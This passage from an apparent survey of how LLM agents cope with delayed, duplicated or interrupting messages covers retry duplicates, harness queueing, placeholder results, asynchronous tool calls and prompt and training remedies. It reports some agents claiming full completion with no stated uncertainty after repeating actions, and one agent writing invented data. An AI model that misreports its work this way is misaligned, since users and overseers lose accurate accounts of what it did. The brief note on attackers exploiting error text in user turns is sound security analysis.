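A late or missing result can also lead the agent to repeat an action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) explains that agent software usually assumes a tool's response shows what the tool did. But if a payment goes through and the confirmation gets lost, the agent sees only a timeout and can't tell whether the payment happened, so it may try again and charge the customer twice.

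*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeated an action after a fault. It tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which makes it much more current than the other tests in this section. The agents carried out tasks such as sending emails, charging customers and releasing software on six simulated services. Each instruction ended with a request that every action happen exactly once. The software then introduced faults, and a hidden record of completed actions showed whether the agent had done anything twice.

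These are the results for the six strongest models together:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|---|
| It went through, but the confirmation got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It went through, but the server reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| It was still on its way and went through 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| It arrived twice and went through both times | Success | 74% |

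The strongest models almost always handled a lost confirmation correctly. After a timeout, they usually checked whether the action had happened and retried only if it hadn't. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4-mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, repeated the action in 18% of these runs.

Checking before retrying can still cause a duplicate if the original request is delayed. Suppose the agent starts a software release and gets a timeout. It checks the list of releases, finds nothing, and starts the release again. The original request then goes through, and the release happens twice. In tests of this situation, GPT-6 Astra repeated the action in 25% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%.

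Waiting before checking didn't help the agents. In all 123 runs where the agent waited at least a minute before trying again, the action happened twice. Nearly all of these agents were using services with a delay before new items show up, and they waited for that delay but counted it from the error. Suppose the agent sends an email and gets a timeout after 30 seconds. The email goes out at 90 seconds, and the Sent folder takes another 120 seconds to show it, so it appears at 210 seconds. If the agent waits 120 seconds from the error, it checks at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again.

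Li proves that checking can't solve this unless the agent knows the longest time a request might take. The request may have been lost, or it may go through later, and the agent can't tell which until the delayed request shows up. To finish the task if the request was lost, the agent has to retry by some time T, so it will also retry by then if the request is only delayed. If the service takes a further time λ to show new items, any request that goes through later than T + λ will cause a duplicate.

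The proof applies to services that can't recognise a repeated request, and it assumes that the agent keeps trying until the task is done. An agent can avoid the problem by stopping and asking a person. In 84 of the runs with a delayed request, the agent never tried again, and the action happened twice in only about 1% of them.

When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has nothing to investigate. Eight of the nine models had almost the same rate of repeated actions, 74% or 75%, which suggests that how carefully the model reads the transcript makes no difference here. The only protection is to send the original request with an idempotency key, a tag that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it. Most of the simulated services didn't accept one. When Li made them all accept keys, four of the models attached one in 98% of runs without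 further help, and their overall rate of repeated actions fell from 28% to 4%.

Many of these duplicates come from the design of the tool, so the model and the harness are only partly responsible. Three commercial harnesses gave results similar to a very simple one when they used the same models. But a harness can cause more duplicates by retrying failed requests automatically. With automatic retries on, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated the action before the model received any sign of a problem.

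The agent may not tell the user that an action was repeated. In 90% of the runs with a repeated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

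## What can the surrounding software do before the model sees the messages?

When a user sends a message during a task, the surrounding software can hold the message until the work is finished, insert it at the next opportunity, cancel the work, or wait for more messages and merge them. Existing products offer all of these options, and each option gives the model a different transcript.

### Four ways to deliver "make it Tuesday"

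The Copilot SDK is a toolkit for building GitHub's coding agent into other software. According to GitHub, it queues messages by default. A turn is all the work that follows from one message, and each new message waits for the current turn to end before starting its own. In the flight example, the model would finish the Monday search and present the results before reading "make it Tuesday". The new message can't come between a call and its result, so it never breaks the pairing rule. But the user has to wait for an answer they no longer want, and if the task includes buying a ticket, the model will buy one for Monday.

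Queueing can also change what a message seems to mean. Suppose the user writes "get the cheapest" during the search, and the model then lists the Monday flights and asks whether to book one. The user only wanted to narrow the search, but the message now looks like an order to buy.

Replit's *Message Queue* lets users edit, delete and reorder waiting messages, so they can fix some of these problems before the model reads anything, but they can also cause new ones. If "make it Tuesday" is waiting with a hotel request, moving the hotel request to the top could make the model change the hotel instead of the flight.

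Steering gets the message to the model sooner. The Copilot SDK adds it as a new user message just before the next request to the model. If a tool is already running, the message waits for that tool to finish. The transcript then shows the tool's result before the message, which makes it look as if the user had seen the Monday list. But the model can start a new search right away, without presenting or booking the Monday flights.

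OpenClaw, an agent that people message through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, steers by default. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that when the model has asked for several tool calls to run one after another, a new message can make the harness skip those that haven't started. For example, if the model had asked for a search for Monday and then a calendar entry, the message "make it Tuesday" could stop the entry from being created. If the two calls were already running in parallel, OpenClaw would let both finish.

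GitHub warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. GitHub gives no figures, but Zou and colleagues found a similar decline when Claude Opus 4.5 received three changes instead of one.

A steering message may also arrive too late, just as the model finishes its answer. The Copilot SDK then moves it to the front of the queue. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system that runs agents across cloud services and personal devices and doesn't turn unused steering messages into queued turns. A late "make it Tuesday" might never reach the model there unless someone sent it again.

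Cancelling the current work avoids both the wait and the unwanted answer. OpenClaw has a mode that stops the current work and starts on the newest message, and Replit has a Pause button that lets the user send a message ahead of the queue. But the new message may add to the old request instead of replacing it. If the user writes "I also need a hotel", cancelling would stop a flight search that they still want.

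With LangChain's *double texting* options, a developer can have a second message interrupt the current task, which halts it, or roll it back, which reverts it. If a user asks for Monday flights and then writes "make it Tuesday", a rollback that also removed the first request would leave the second with nothing to refer to. The developer can also have the software reject the second message, in which case the user gets Monday's flights and has to ask again.

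The remaining option is to merge messages. OpenClaw can combine waiting messages into a single turn once half a second passes without a new one. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that merges waiting text messages into one prompt but runs commands individually. If the user writes "make it Tuesday" and then "no, Wednesday", merging avoids a pointless search for Tuesday. But it also puts unrelated requests together, so if another message is about a hotel, the new day could seem to apply to both bookings.

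Merging can change the order of messages. Taken literally, the rule in *Sema Code* gathers every later text message in the queue, which would move some of them ahead of commands that the user typed earlier. When more than 20 messages are waiting, OpenClaw by default drops the oldest and gives the model a summary of them, so the model may see a correction only in the summary's wording.

GitHub, OpenClaw and Replit explain how these options work, but their documentation includes no test of which one leads to better answers. Zou and colleagues measured success after inserting messages between an agent's actions, but didn't compare this with queueing the same messages or cancelling the work.

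### When the queue causes the disorder

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out rules for harnesses, based on building one called Crewroom and trying ten others. One rule is that each message should reach the model in exactly one request. A harness can easily break this rule if a message arrives just as a turn is ending, or if two parts of the software keep separate queues.

Cursor users have reported this fault. *Message queue regression again* describes a January 2026 version, running Claude Opus 4.5, in which a queued message sometimes interrupted the agent and ran immediately, then ran again because it had stayed in the queue. A reply in the thread called this the return of a known bug. *Queue Message bug* describes a February version that also sent messages immediately while adding them to the queue. The problem seemed to go away when the user changed the queue setting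 and changed it back.

Sending "make it Tuesday" twice might only waste a search. But a repeated "make it a day later" would move the flight to Wednesday, and a repeated "book it" could buy two tickets. This is a harness fault by the test in the first section, because the model has no control over when Cursor sends a message, and a careful person reading the transcript would also think the user had asked twice.

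Messages can also arrive at the wrong time. In *Queued messages interrupt agent* (November 2025), a user had chosen "Send after current message", but messages still interrupted the agent after tool calls. A support reply said this was probably a bug if the setting was correct.

Some apparent faults come from settings. In *Queued messages not being processed in order*, the user found that Cursor was set to send messages immediately, apparently by default. The same setting might explain *Queued items executing immediately*, where all the waiting messages ran at once after about five seconds, but the thread doesn't confirm it.

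The user in *Messages always queueing now* had the opposite complaint in February 2026. They expected Cursor to deliver a queued message before the agent's next file edit or search, but it waited until the agent had finished everything. The support reply treated this as a possible bug. Two months later, in *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models* (2026), another reply described the same behavior as intended. The setting's wording may have contributed to the confusion, since "after current message" could mean after the agent's next step or after its whole turn.

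### Stand-in results

After a cancellation, a harness can satisfy the pairing rule by supplying a placeholder for the missing result. AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, does this when a user interrupts an agent that is waiting for confirmation or for an outside tool. It gives each pending call a result marked as interrupted by the user, and the agent can then accept a new message. OpenClaw supplies error results for the calls it skips.

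With a stand-in, the flight transcript would contain the Monday request, the search call, a note that the user interrupted the search, and "make it Tuesday". This transcript is valid, keeps the events in order, and contains no Monday flights that the model could mistake for Tuesday's.

A harness has to save the stand-in properly, though. In *How to cleanly stop the workflow of the react agent*, a developer's code added "Operation cancelled by user." when the user declined an action. The software still raised an error because a call had no matching result, so the message apparently never reached the saved transcript.

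A stand-in can also be false. *Nexus* points out that a remote action may continue after the harness stops waiting for it. Joshi found a similar problem by pressing Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end in all three attempts. If it had been booking the Monday ticket, the transcript would suggest that the purchase had failed, and the model could then buy a Tuesday ticket, leaving the user with both.

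Joshi therefore recommends separate wording for calls that never started and calls whose outcome is unknown. If the outcome is unknown, the stand-in should tell the model to check before repeating the action. Crewroom did this correctly in three runs where Joshi shut it down during a command and then resumed the session. But after a crash, it also labels calls that never started as unknown. Checking isn't completely safe either. Li's tests showed that a delayed request can go through after the check.

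### Symbols for results that don't exist yet

A stand-in can also represent a call that is still running. Feng and colleagues' AsyncFC system immediately returns a symbol called a future for each call, which the model can use in place of the missing result.

For example, the model calls the Monday flight search and gets back a symbol, say F1. The symbol satisfies the pairing rule, so the model can continue while the search runs. It can call another function to find the cheapest flight in F1, and AsyncFC holds that call until the list exists. When the search finishes, AsyncFC waits for the next break between the model's turns and adds a user message stating what F1 contains. If the model needs the actual flights before it can continue, it can call "await_future".

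AsyncFC changes only the tool descriptions that the model reads, so that functions can accept and return these symbols. Developers don't have to retrain the model or rewrite the tools.

Running calls in the background could cause errors if one depends on another. To avoid this, AsyncFC by default runs them one at a time, in the order the model made them. It then saves time only because the model keeps writing while they run. Developers can save more time by stating what each function reads and changes. Two functions that only read a calendar can run together, but a function that reads it has to wait for an earlier one that changes it. If a call fails, AsyncFC cancels the calls that depend on it and tells the model which call failed and which were cancelled.

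Feng and colleagues measured both speed and accuracy. These are three of their comparisons:

| Test | Model | Accuracy with ordinary calls | Accuracy with AsyncFC | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software (300 tasks) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.0% | 79.3% | 1.40 times |
| Multi-turn function calls (150 tasks) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 65.3% | 1.17 times |
| Multi-step questions (50 pairs) | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 75.0% | 1.24 times |

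In the software tasks, the tools ran with their natural delays. Just running calls from the same turn in parallel made the agent only 1.04 times as fast, so most of the gain came from AsyncFC. In the function-calling test, the researchers added a ten-second delay to each call.

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and the difference on software tasks was a single task. These results don't rule out a small loss, especially in the smaller tests. For example, GPT-4o's score on a set of web searches fell from 54.8% to 53.2%.

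These results look much better than AsyncTool's, perhaps because AsyncFC gives the model both a symbol to work with and an approved way to wait. But the tasks were different, so the comparison can't show how much these two features mattered.

AsyncFC could also make the arrival-order flight transcript valid. F1 would follow the search call, then "make it Tuesday", and finally the Monday list, labelled as F1. The model would still have to connect F1 to the Monday search. The list would also arrive under the user role, which would make it harder to tell the harness's messages from the user's. Feng and colleagues didn't test interruptions, so their results don't show how well models would handle this.

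### Running tools out of order and showing results in order

Even an ordinary harness may receive results out of order when it runs several tools at once. Joshi recommends matching each result to its call by identifier and storing the results in the order of the calls. The model then reads the results in the same order regardless of which tool finishes first.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to calls that the model hasn't made yet. The system is for coding agents, which often wait for tests and builds. It's based on a technique from computer processors, which can run instructions out of order as long as the results take effect in order.

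While a tool is running, a smaller model guesses the next call. A third model guesses what that call will return, so that the smaller model can guess further ahead. TomasuLLM runs these calls early in private copies of the project. The main model never sees the guessed results. When it makes a call that matches one of the guesses, the harness checks whether the result of the early run is still good:

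- The files it read must be unchanged.
- Its output must be in the expected form.
- Any changes it made must still apply.

If the result passes, the main model gets it without waiting for the full run. Otherwise, the harness discards it and runs the call normally.

In one recorded task, TomasuLLM ran an early syntax check on a file, and the main model then edited the file. The harness detected the change, discarded the result and ran the check again. In Async-RBench, the model itself would have had to detect that such a result was stale.

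Some calls are too risky to run early, including guessed edits, server restarts and requests to outside services, such as flight searches.

With Qwen3.8-27B as the main model, TomasuLLM was 1.31 times as fast on 100 software-fixing tasks and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks. On 18 much longer programming tasks, it made the same progress 1.27 times as fast. The speedup takes a lot of extra computing, including almost as much additional GPU time as a second ordinary session.

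The speedup didn't reduce the share of software-fixing tasks the agent solved, which averaged 41.7% over three runs both with and without TomasuLLM. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was plus or minus 4.3 percentage points. Yu and colleagues examined 4,010 of the harness's checks on the longer tasks and found no case where it had wrongly accepted a result. In a separate test, they introduced 20 hidden problems, such as a file that changed after the early run, and TomasuLLM caught or avoided all of them.

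TomasuLLM leaves the main model and its prompts unchanged, and the transcript looks as if the tools had run one after another. This keeps out-of-order results from reaching the model but doesn't make the model better at handling them. In a harness that showed results as they arrived, the same model would be just as likely to accept a stale offer or act on a duplicate. Delivering subagents' results in batches has the same limitation.

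Software can hide the disorder here because it can check whether a file has changed. When a user writes "make it Tuesday", though, no such check can establish whether the message replaces a search, adds another one or refers to a hotel. The harness can choose when to deliver the message and label it clearly, but the model still has to work out what the user means.

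## How much do prompts help?

Changing the words the model reads is the easiest remedy to try. A user can repeat an earlier request, a developer can write a standing instruction, and a harness can attach a note to a late message. Researchers have tested examples of each on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Terra, none of which is among the strongest models of December 2026.

### Saying everything again

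When a request arrives in pieces, the obvious fix is to repeat the pieces. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, which they call Recap, the conversation ran as before until the user had revealed everything. The user then told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, listed all the pieces and asked it to try again. In the second, called Snowball, the user repeated every earlier piece each time they added a new one. These are average scores, in percent, on code, database queries, function calls and arithmetic:

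| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| As a list of pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, repeating the earlier ones (Snowball) | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time, with a list at the end (Recap) | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered about half of what GPT-4o had lost, and slightly less than half for GPT-4o-mini. Snowball recovered 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. (The paper's own estimate of 15–20% fits only GPT-4o.)

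Recap's lead is hard to interpret because Recap also gave the model an extra attempt and told it that its earlier answer was wrong, and no condition tested either of these without the list. A plain "that's wrong, try again" might have produced some of the same improvement. Recap is also hard to use in practice, because users don't know in advance which message will be their last.

Snowball is more realistic, but the messages get long. A user with five pieces of information would send 15 in total, counting repeats (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5).

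The last Snowball message contains the whole request, just as the single list does, yet GPT-4o scored 65.3% with Snowball and 90.9% with the list. The difference is the conversation before that message. Li and colleagues recovered only about a seventh of the loss when they removed just the model's old replies. But a user can remove both the old replies and the scattered messages by starting a new conversation with the full request.

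Laban and colleagues recommend combining the pieces into one request, and suggest asking the model to write it. However, they tested a list made from their own pieces. A list written by the model could omit something or settle a question the user had left open.

In another test, GPT-4o's system prompt included a sentence warning that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask questions. The average score rose only from 59.1% to 60.2%. Code scores improved by nearly 7 points, but function-call scores fell by 6.

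### Withdrawing an outdated assumption

Repeating a request does not tell the model to drop its earlier guess. Lin and colleagues tested an instruction that does, which they call rollback. After the user's clarification, they told the model to discard its previous assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. In the example of the memo written for a board meeting, the model would start a new memo for the engineering postmortem instead of adding root causes to the old one.

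Rollback raised the success rate to 27.5%, from 17.5% with an ordinary clarification. It also lowered the average score for traces of the old reading from 0.100 to zero.

The test was small. All the follow-up experiments together had 200 trials, and these percentages would fit 7 successes in 40 runs without the instruction and 11 in 40 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The tasks were probably also harder than those in the main test, where success rates were more than twice as high even when the ambiguous request came first. Nearly three-quarters of the answers still failed after rollback, although the judge found no trace of the old reading in any of them. Lin and colleagues present the result as a check on their explanation and don't claim that the instruction is a general fix.

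Several other sensible-sounding prompts left more of the old reading in place:

| What the model worked from | Success | Traces of the old reading |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary conversation | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| The conversation, with step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| A summary | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| A record of its single current understanding | 44.6% | 0.295 |

The summary gave the best success rate but also increased the traces. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries turned an open question into a settled one. For example, a summary might record that the user wants a memo for the board when the user has said only "review".

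Listing several possible readings did even worse, with a trace score of 1.029. As the number of readings rose from one to five, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 4.7% to 19.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 22.6% to 5.0%. When a model lists the old reading as a possibility, that reading stays in the text, and the model may keep using it after the user has ruled it out.

Preventing the guess seems to work better. In another small comparison, the models committed to a wrong reading in 40% of cases when they answered directly, in 27.3% when told to list their assumptions, and in none when told to ask first. Asking first still left some traces of the wrong reading in the final answers, but a two-phase instruction to settle the ambiguity and then write the answer from scratch left none.

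Asking for clarification adds an exchange with the user, and someone who has just interrupted a long job to say "make it Tuesday" may not want to answer a question about it. All of these tasks were ambiguous by design, so the experiment can't show how often the same instruction would produce needless questions. In a related test, models told to ask when uncertain asked every time, compared with 15% of the time without the instruction.

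### Vouching for an update

Wu and colleagues addressed a different problem, which was that models often doubted corrections inserted into their reasoning. They surrounded the correction with a few sentences in the model's own voice. Before the correction, they added a statement that an update had arrived from the user. After it, they added "I have verified that the update is provided by the user" and a statement that the reasoning needed to change accordingly.

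The comparison condition inserted the same correction between tags, without the guidance. On school arithmetic and the harder MATH-500 set, the guidance removed the loss for the three main models. On competition maths and programming it only reduced the loss, and Qwen3-8B still had particular trouble with programming. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 also stayed below its uninterrupted score. The guidance affected GPT-OSS-120B less than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

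Rewording the prompt didn't significantly change the result, so the exact phrasing doesn't seem to matter. But both versions include the sender's identity, an assurance that the update is reliable, and an instruction to use it, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

The guidance adds little to the model's reasoning time. The model has to reason for longer after a correction, but usually for less time than it would need to start again. When GPT-OSS received a correction during a programming task, its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the uninterrupted length, however late the correction came. Adding a request to hurry made no significant difference to accuracy and shortened the reasoning only in some cases.

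Developers can't use this remedy with most commercial models because the interfaces don't give them access to the reasoning. The nearest alternative is to send the correction as a new user message. This did clearly worse on competition maths, but the message also lacked the extra sentences, so either its position or its wording could explain the gap.

The wording is also risky because the model hasn't verified anything. The harness identifies who sent the correction and writes the sentence on the model's behalf. If a faulty harness added the same sentence to a subagent's report, the model would have good reason to treat the report as the user's instruction.

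### Rebuilding the plan after every result

For agents that receive results from subagents, Zeng and colleagues tested a more general instruction. Whenever a result arrived, the main agent had to rebuild its whole remaining plan from the current state of the task, while keeping completed work. Normally, the agent decides for itself whether a result calls for a new plan. These are the response scores, out of 100:

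| Agent | Agent decides | Rebuild every time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.7 | 42.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.1 | 34.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.2 | 21.9 | 2.7 |

The agents also made 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. For Terra and Luna, most of the extra calls came from the main agent. For Gemini, they were split about evenly between the main agent and its subagents.

Zeng and colleagues didn't report whether the agents followed the instruction. If they mostly ignored it, a harness that enforced it might achieve much more. If they did rebuild their plans and still responded badly, a lack of replanning wasn't the problem. The increase in calls doesn't show which happened. Terra made about 48 calls per run in the main test, so the increase comes to roughly four or five. The tasks started with about three subagents on average, so the extra calls would be enough for a new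 plan after each result, but an agent could also have used them for something else.

Following the instruction may not be enough. An agent that thinks the old shopping offer is newer than the $42 agreement will carry that mistake into the rest of its work when it rebuilds its plan. Making a new plan after a duplicate message only gives the agent a chance to repeat something it has already done. An agent that finishes before the scored result arrives can't apply the instruction to that result.

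The overall scores could also hide gains in some scenarios and losses in others. For example, the instruction might help when a result widens the scope of the work but hurt when the same result arrives twice.

### The same advice in two places

A harness that adds a notice also has to decide where to put it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied this in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, using failed tool calls and 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The model should repeat the call if the failure was temporary, correct a value if the value caused the failure, and stop and tell the user if the failure was permanent. The researchers wrote short advice for each kind of failure. The advice for temporary failures included the sentence "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

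When the error was in the tool message, as usual, and came without advice, five of the first six models repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. Adding the advice to the tool message improved the next action for five of the six. Moving the error into a note in the user's message also helped five of the six, even without advice, but it made two models worse at stopping after a permanent failure. With the same advice in both positions, putting the error in the user's message worked better for four models and significantly worse for none.

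In that first study, moving the error also meant deleting the failed call from the transcript. This led Llama-3.1-8B to keep calling tools after permanent failures. Adding the instruction "Do not call any tool again" never stopped it in 60 trials. When a new user message followed the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 trials.

A second study therefore kept the failed call and its result, and put the note in a user turn after them. This worked better than advice inside the tool message for five of seven smaller models and five of six larger ones. But the note also repeated the failed call and its error, which the advice in the tool message didn't, so some of the benefit may come from the repetition rather than the position.

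The effect also appears outside made-up conversations. At failure points taken from real coding sessions, two Qwen3.6 models chose the right next action 56% and 58% of the time with the note in a user turn, each 34 points higher than without any note.

Woo and colleagues then built the notes into the program that runs the model and tested them on whole tasks. On the ToolMaze benchmark, the notes raised the pass rate after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. They made no measurable difference on the Loud/Quiet benchmark. In a small test with a coding agent, a service blocked access to data the agent needed. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it did so in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other, and sometimes wrote a results file with invented data.

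Putting notices in the user turn has drawbacks. An error message can contain text from an outside program, and moving it there gives that text more authority, which an attacker could exploit. It also makes the harness's messages harder to tell from the user's, which may have contributed to the approvals that Claude Code invented. The advice to retry is dangerous for payments, because Li's tests showed that a request can still go through after a timeout. The tools in the first two studies only read data, so repeated calls did no harm.

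The best role for a notice may also depend on the model's training. Woo and colleagues cite an engineering report on coding agents in which reminders worked worse under the system role than under the user role. Anthropic's advice on interruptions differs between Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which also suggests that no single role suits every model.

These notices were all about errors. A note that a result is stale, or that the user wrote before seeing it, might also work better in a user turn, but the experiments didn't test such notes.

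### Timestamps, numbers and labels

A harness can also timestamp or number each message, or add a label such as "sent while you were working". None of these five research groups measured how much any of these practices helps on its own.

Wu and colleagues come closest to such a label with the sentences they put around a correction, which state who sent it. But those sentences also describe the correction as trustworthy and instruct the model to act on it. Anthropic's wording for interruptions gives the timing without describing anything as trustworthy.

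The line numbers in Gupta and colleagues' shuffled prompts weren't enough to make small models put the lines back in order. The study had no version without the numbers, so they may still have helped somewhat.

Timestamps should be most useful when results contradict each other. If the old shopping offer were stamped 10:05 and the agreement 10:20, the agent could see which came first. But the harness would have to record when the offer was made. If it recorded only when the report of it arrived, the old offer would look more recent than the agreement.

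### Missing information or more care

Some of these prompts give the model information it couldn't reliably work out from the transcript, such as who sent an update or whether a failed call is worth repeating. Asking the user first also helps fill such gaps, because the answer supplies the missing fact. Instructions to rebuild the plan or reason step by step add no facts and only encourage more care. Snowball and rollback are somewhere in between. Snowball puts old facts where the model is more likely to use them, and rollback states explicitly that the clarification replaces the earlier guess.

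The gains can't be ranked directly because the experiments used different models, tasks and scores. But one comparison on ToolMaze suggests that accurate information can matter more than its position. Woo and colleagues tested a harness that was given the exact fault they had introduced. It put its advice in the tool message, generally the weaker position, and still scored 17 to 19 points higher than the automatic notes in the user turn. The automatic system had to infer the kind of fault from the error text. It gave the right advice for only 30% of the visible errors, the wrong advice for 4%, and none for the rest.

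A harness therefore has reason to pass on the information it has before asking the model to be careful. In Async-RBench, a note that a result was a replay would have taken only a few words. It would also have been safer than a general instruction to discard old assumptions. That instruction suits a correction such as "make it Tuesday", but it could make the model abandon the flight search when the user adds "I also need a hotel".

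## Can a model be trained or rebuilt to take input at any time?

Prompts don't change the model, which was trained mostly on orderly turns. Researchers have also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the behavior they want. Others leave the model unmodified but change how they run it, so that it can take in new messages while it is still writing.

### The first proposals

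Two research groups proposed agents of this kind in late 2024. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2024) found that even the strongest models of the time handled out-of-order messages poorly. They built a voice agent around a program that moves between a fixed set of states in response to events, such as a tool returning a result. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o to work with it, but described the results without measuring accuracy.

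In *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling*, Gim, Lee and Zhong (2024) borrowed the interrupt from computing. The model keeps writing after it calls a function, and the harness interrupts it with the result when the function returns. They fine-tuned two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on simulated interrupts. They also tried interruptions by users, but measured only speed, not how often a model would respond correctly to an interruption such as "make it Tuesday".

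### Calls the model can take back

In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) let the user's words arrive in pieces too. Their agent, meant for voice assistants, starts work before the user has finished speaking. The harness passes on the request three or six words at a time, tagging the last batch as final and the others as partial updates.

At each step, the model writes some reasoning and then makes a numbered tool call, pauses, or gives its final answer. New words from the user and tool results interrupt whatever it is writing. If it answers before the user has finished, or pauses when there is nothing left to wait for, the harness sends an error message and has it try again.

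Because the calls are numbered, the model can correct earlier ones. Suppose the user says "find me a flight to Denver on Monday, actually, make it Tuesday". The model may already have made call 1, a search for Monday, when the correction arrives. It then writes call 1 again with Tuesday, and the new version replaces the old one. The model can also remove a call, and the harness then cancels any others that depended on it.

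If the Monday list hasn't reached the transcript yet, the harness discards it and tells the model not to expect it. If it has already arrived, the model has to work out for itself that the list is stale.

Because buying the wrong ticket does more harm than searching for the wrong day, Hooper and colleagues sorted the tools by hand. Tools that only read information can run immediately. Tools that change something run only after the user has finished and the model has either paused or made a call with a higher number than any before it. The harness treats either the pause or the new call as a sign that the model has finished correcting its earlier calls. If the model starts a new call before fixing an old one, the wrong purchase could go through.

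All of this happens within a single request, so the experiments don't cover a correction, such as "make it Tuesday", that comes a minute after the user has finished speaking.

### Training with a simulated clock

To learn to take input at any time, a model needs examples in which messages arrive at realistic moments. Hooper and colleagues made them with a simulated clock that counts tokens instead of seconds. They assumed the model writes between 100 and 200 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second, a tool that takes 0.8 seconds returns its result after the model has written 80 tokens. The software holds each event until the clock reaches the event's time, then interrupts the model. If the model pauses, the clock jumps to the next event.

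A speech synthesiser read each user request aloud, and another program found when each word occurred. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, worked out the earliest point at which each correct call was possible and wrote the reasoning that leads up to it. In 10% of the examples, the model makes a wrong call from incomplete information and later changes or removes it.

The training ignores the last token before each interruption. Otherwise, the model might learn to break off at that point by itself.

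### Accuracy and speed

Hooper and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They tested them on HotpotQA, whose questions need several searches, and TinyAgent, which consists of tasks for an assistant on a laptop. These are the percentages of correct results:

| Input | Fine-tuning | Qwen, HotpotQA | Qwen, TinyAgent | Llama, HotpotQA | Llama, TinyAgent |
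|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turns | None | 17.2 | 3.2 | 15.1 | 1.5 |
| In turns | Ordinary | 68.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| At any time | None | 20.1 | 2.3 | 13.9 | 2.1 |
| At any time | Ordinary | 33.4 | 14.3 | 23.6 | 10.8 |
| At any time | With the clock | 67.5 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 65.2 |

When input could arrive at any time, models trained with the clock scored 34 to 54 points higher than models given ordinary fine-tuning. Some of that gain must come from learning the tags and numbered calls, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach. The improvement over untrained models is less informative, because those models did just as badly when they took turns.

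Training removed most of the harm from starting early, but the clock-trained models were still 1.1 to 3.5 points less accurate than models that had ordinary fine-tuning and waited for the whole request.

The clock-trained models were 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast as ordinary turn-taking models. On TinyAgent, for example, Llama's average delay fell from 5.0 to 2.5 seconds.

Fine-tuning isn't always necessary for a speedup. Feng and colleagues sped up unmodified models with AsyncFC, though only by overlapping the model's work with that of its tools. Hooper and colleagues also tried their method on OpenAI's Realtime 1.5, giving it examples in the prompt instead of training it. The model was 1.3 times as fast on HotpotQA, with accuracy 0.6 points lower, and 1.7 times as fast on TinyAgent, with accuracy 1.7 points lower. A stronger model may learn the format from a few examples, in which case training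 matters mainly for small models.

### When people change their minds

The requests in those benchmarks were tidy. For a harder test, 24 people spoke their own requests, with "um", pauses and changes of mind partway through. Hooper and colleagues kept 177 of these after removing those that made no sense or that the tools couldn't fulfil.

| Model | Input | Correct | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
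| Qwen2.5-3B | In turns, ordinary fine-tuning | 22.0% | 9.3 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-3B | At any time, trained with the clock | 13.6% | 14.3 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 3B | In turns, ordinary fine-tuning | 19.2% | 5.6 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 3B | At any time, trained with the clock | 15.3% | 9.3 seconds |

On this test, the most relevant one for interruptions, the clock-trained models were less accurate and also slower, because they got stuck repeating actions. The delays are averages over only 10 requests. One likely reason for the failure is that the models had trained on synthetic readings of written requests, few of which needed any correction.

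The scoring may also have affected the results. The people and models who prepared the reference answers had to keep the first tool calls, even when the user changed their mind. TinyAgent's scoring runs the reference calls and compares the outcome with what the agent did. If the scoring worked the same way here, an agent that correctly cancelled an email could fail for not sending it. But this would lower the scores of both kinds of agent, so it doesn't readily explain the gap between them.

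### Shuffling the training conversations

Developers could also fine-tune a model on conversations whose turns are out of order. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) shuffled 10,000 conversations they had selected for training. In one version they swapped neighbouring question-and-answer pairs, and in others they rearranged larger blocks.

They measured consistency by looking at the people, places and things that each answer mentions:

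- Anchoring is 2 × (things the answer shares with earlier turns) / (things in the answer + things in earlier turns).
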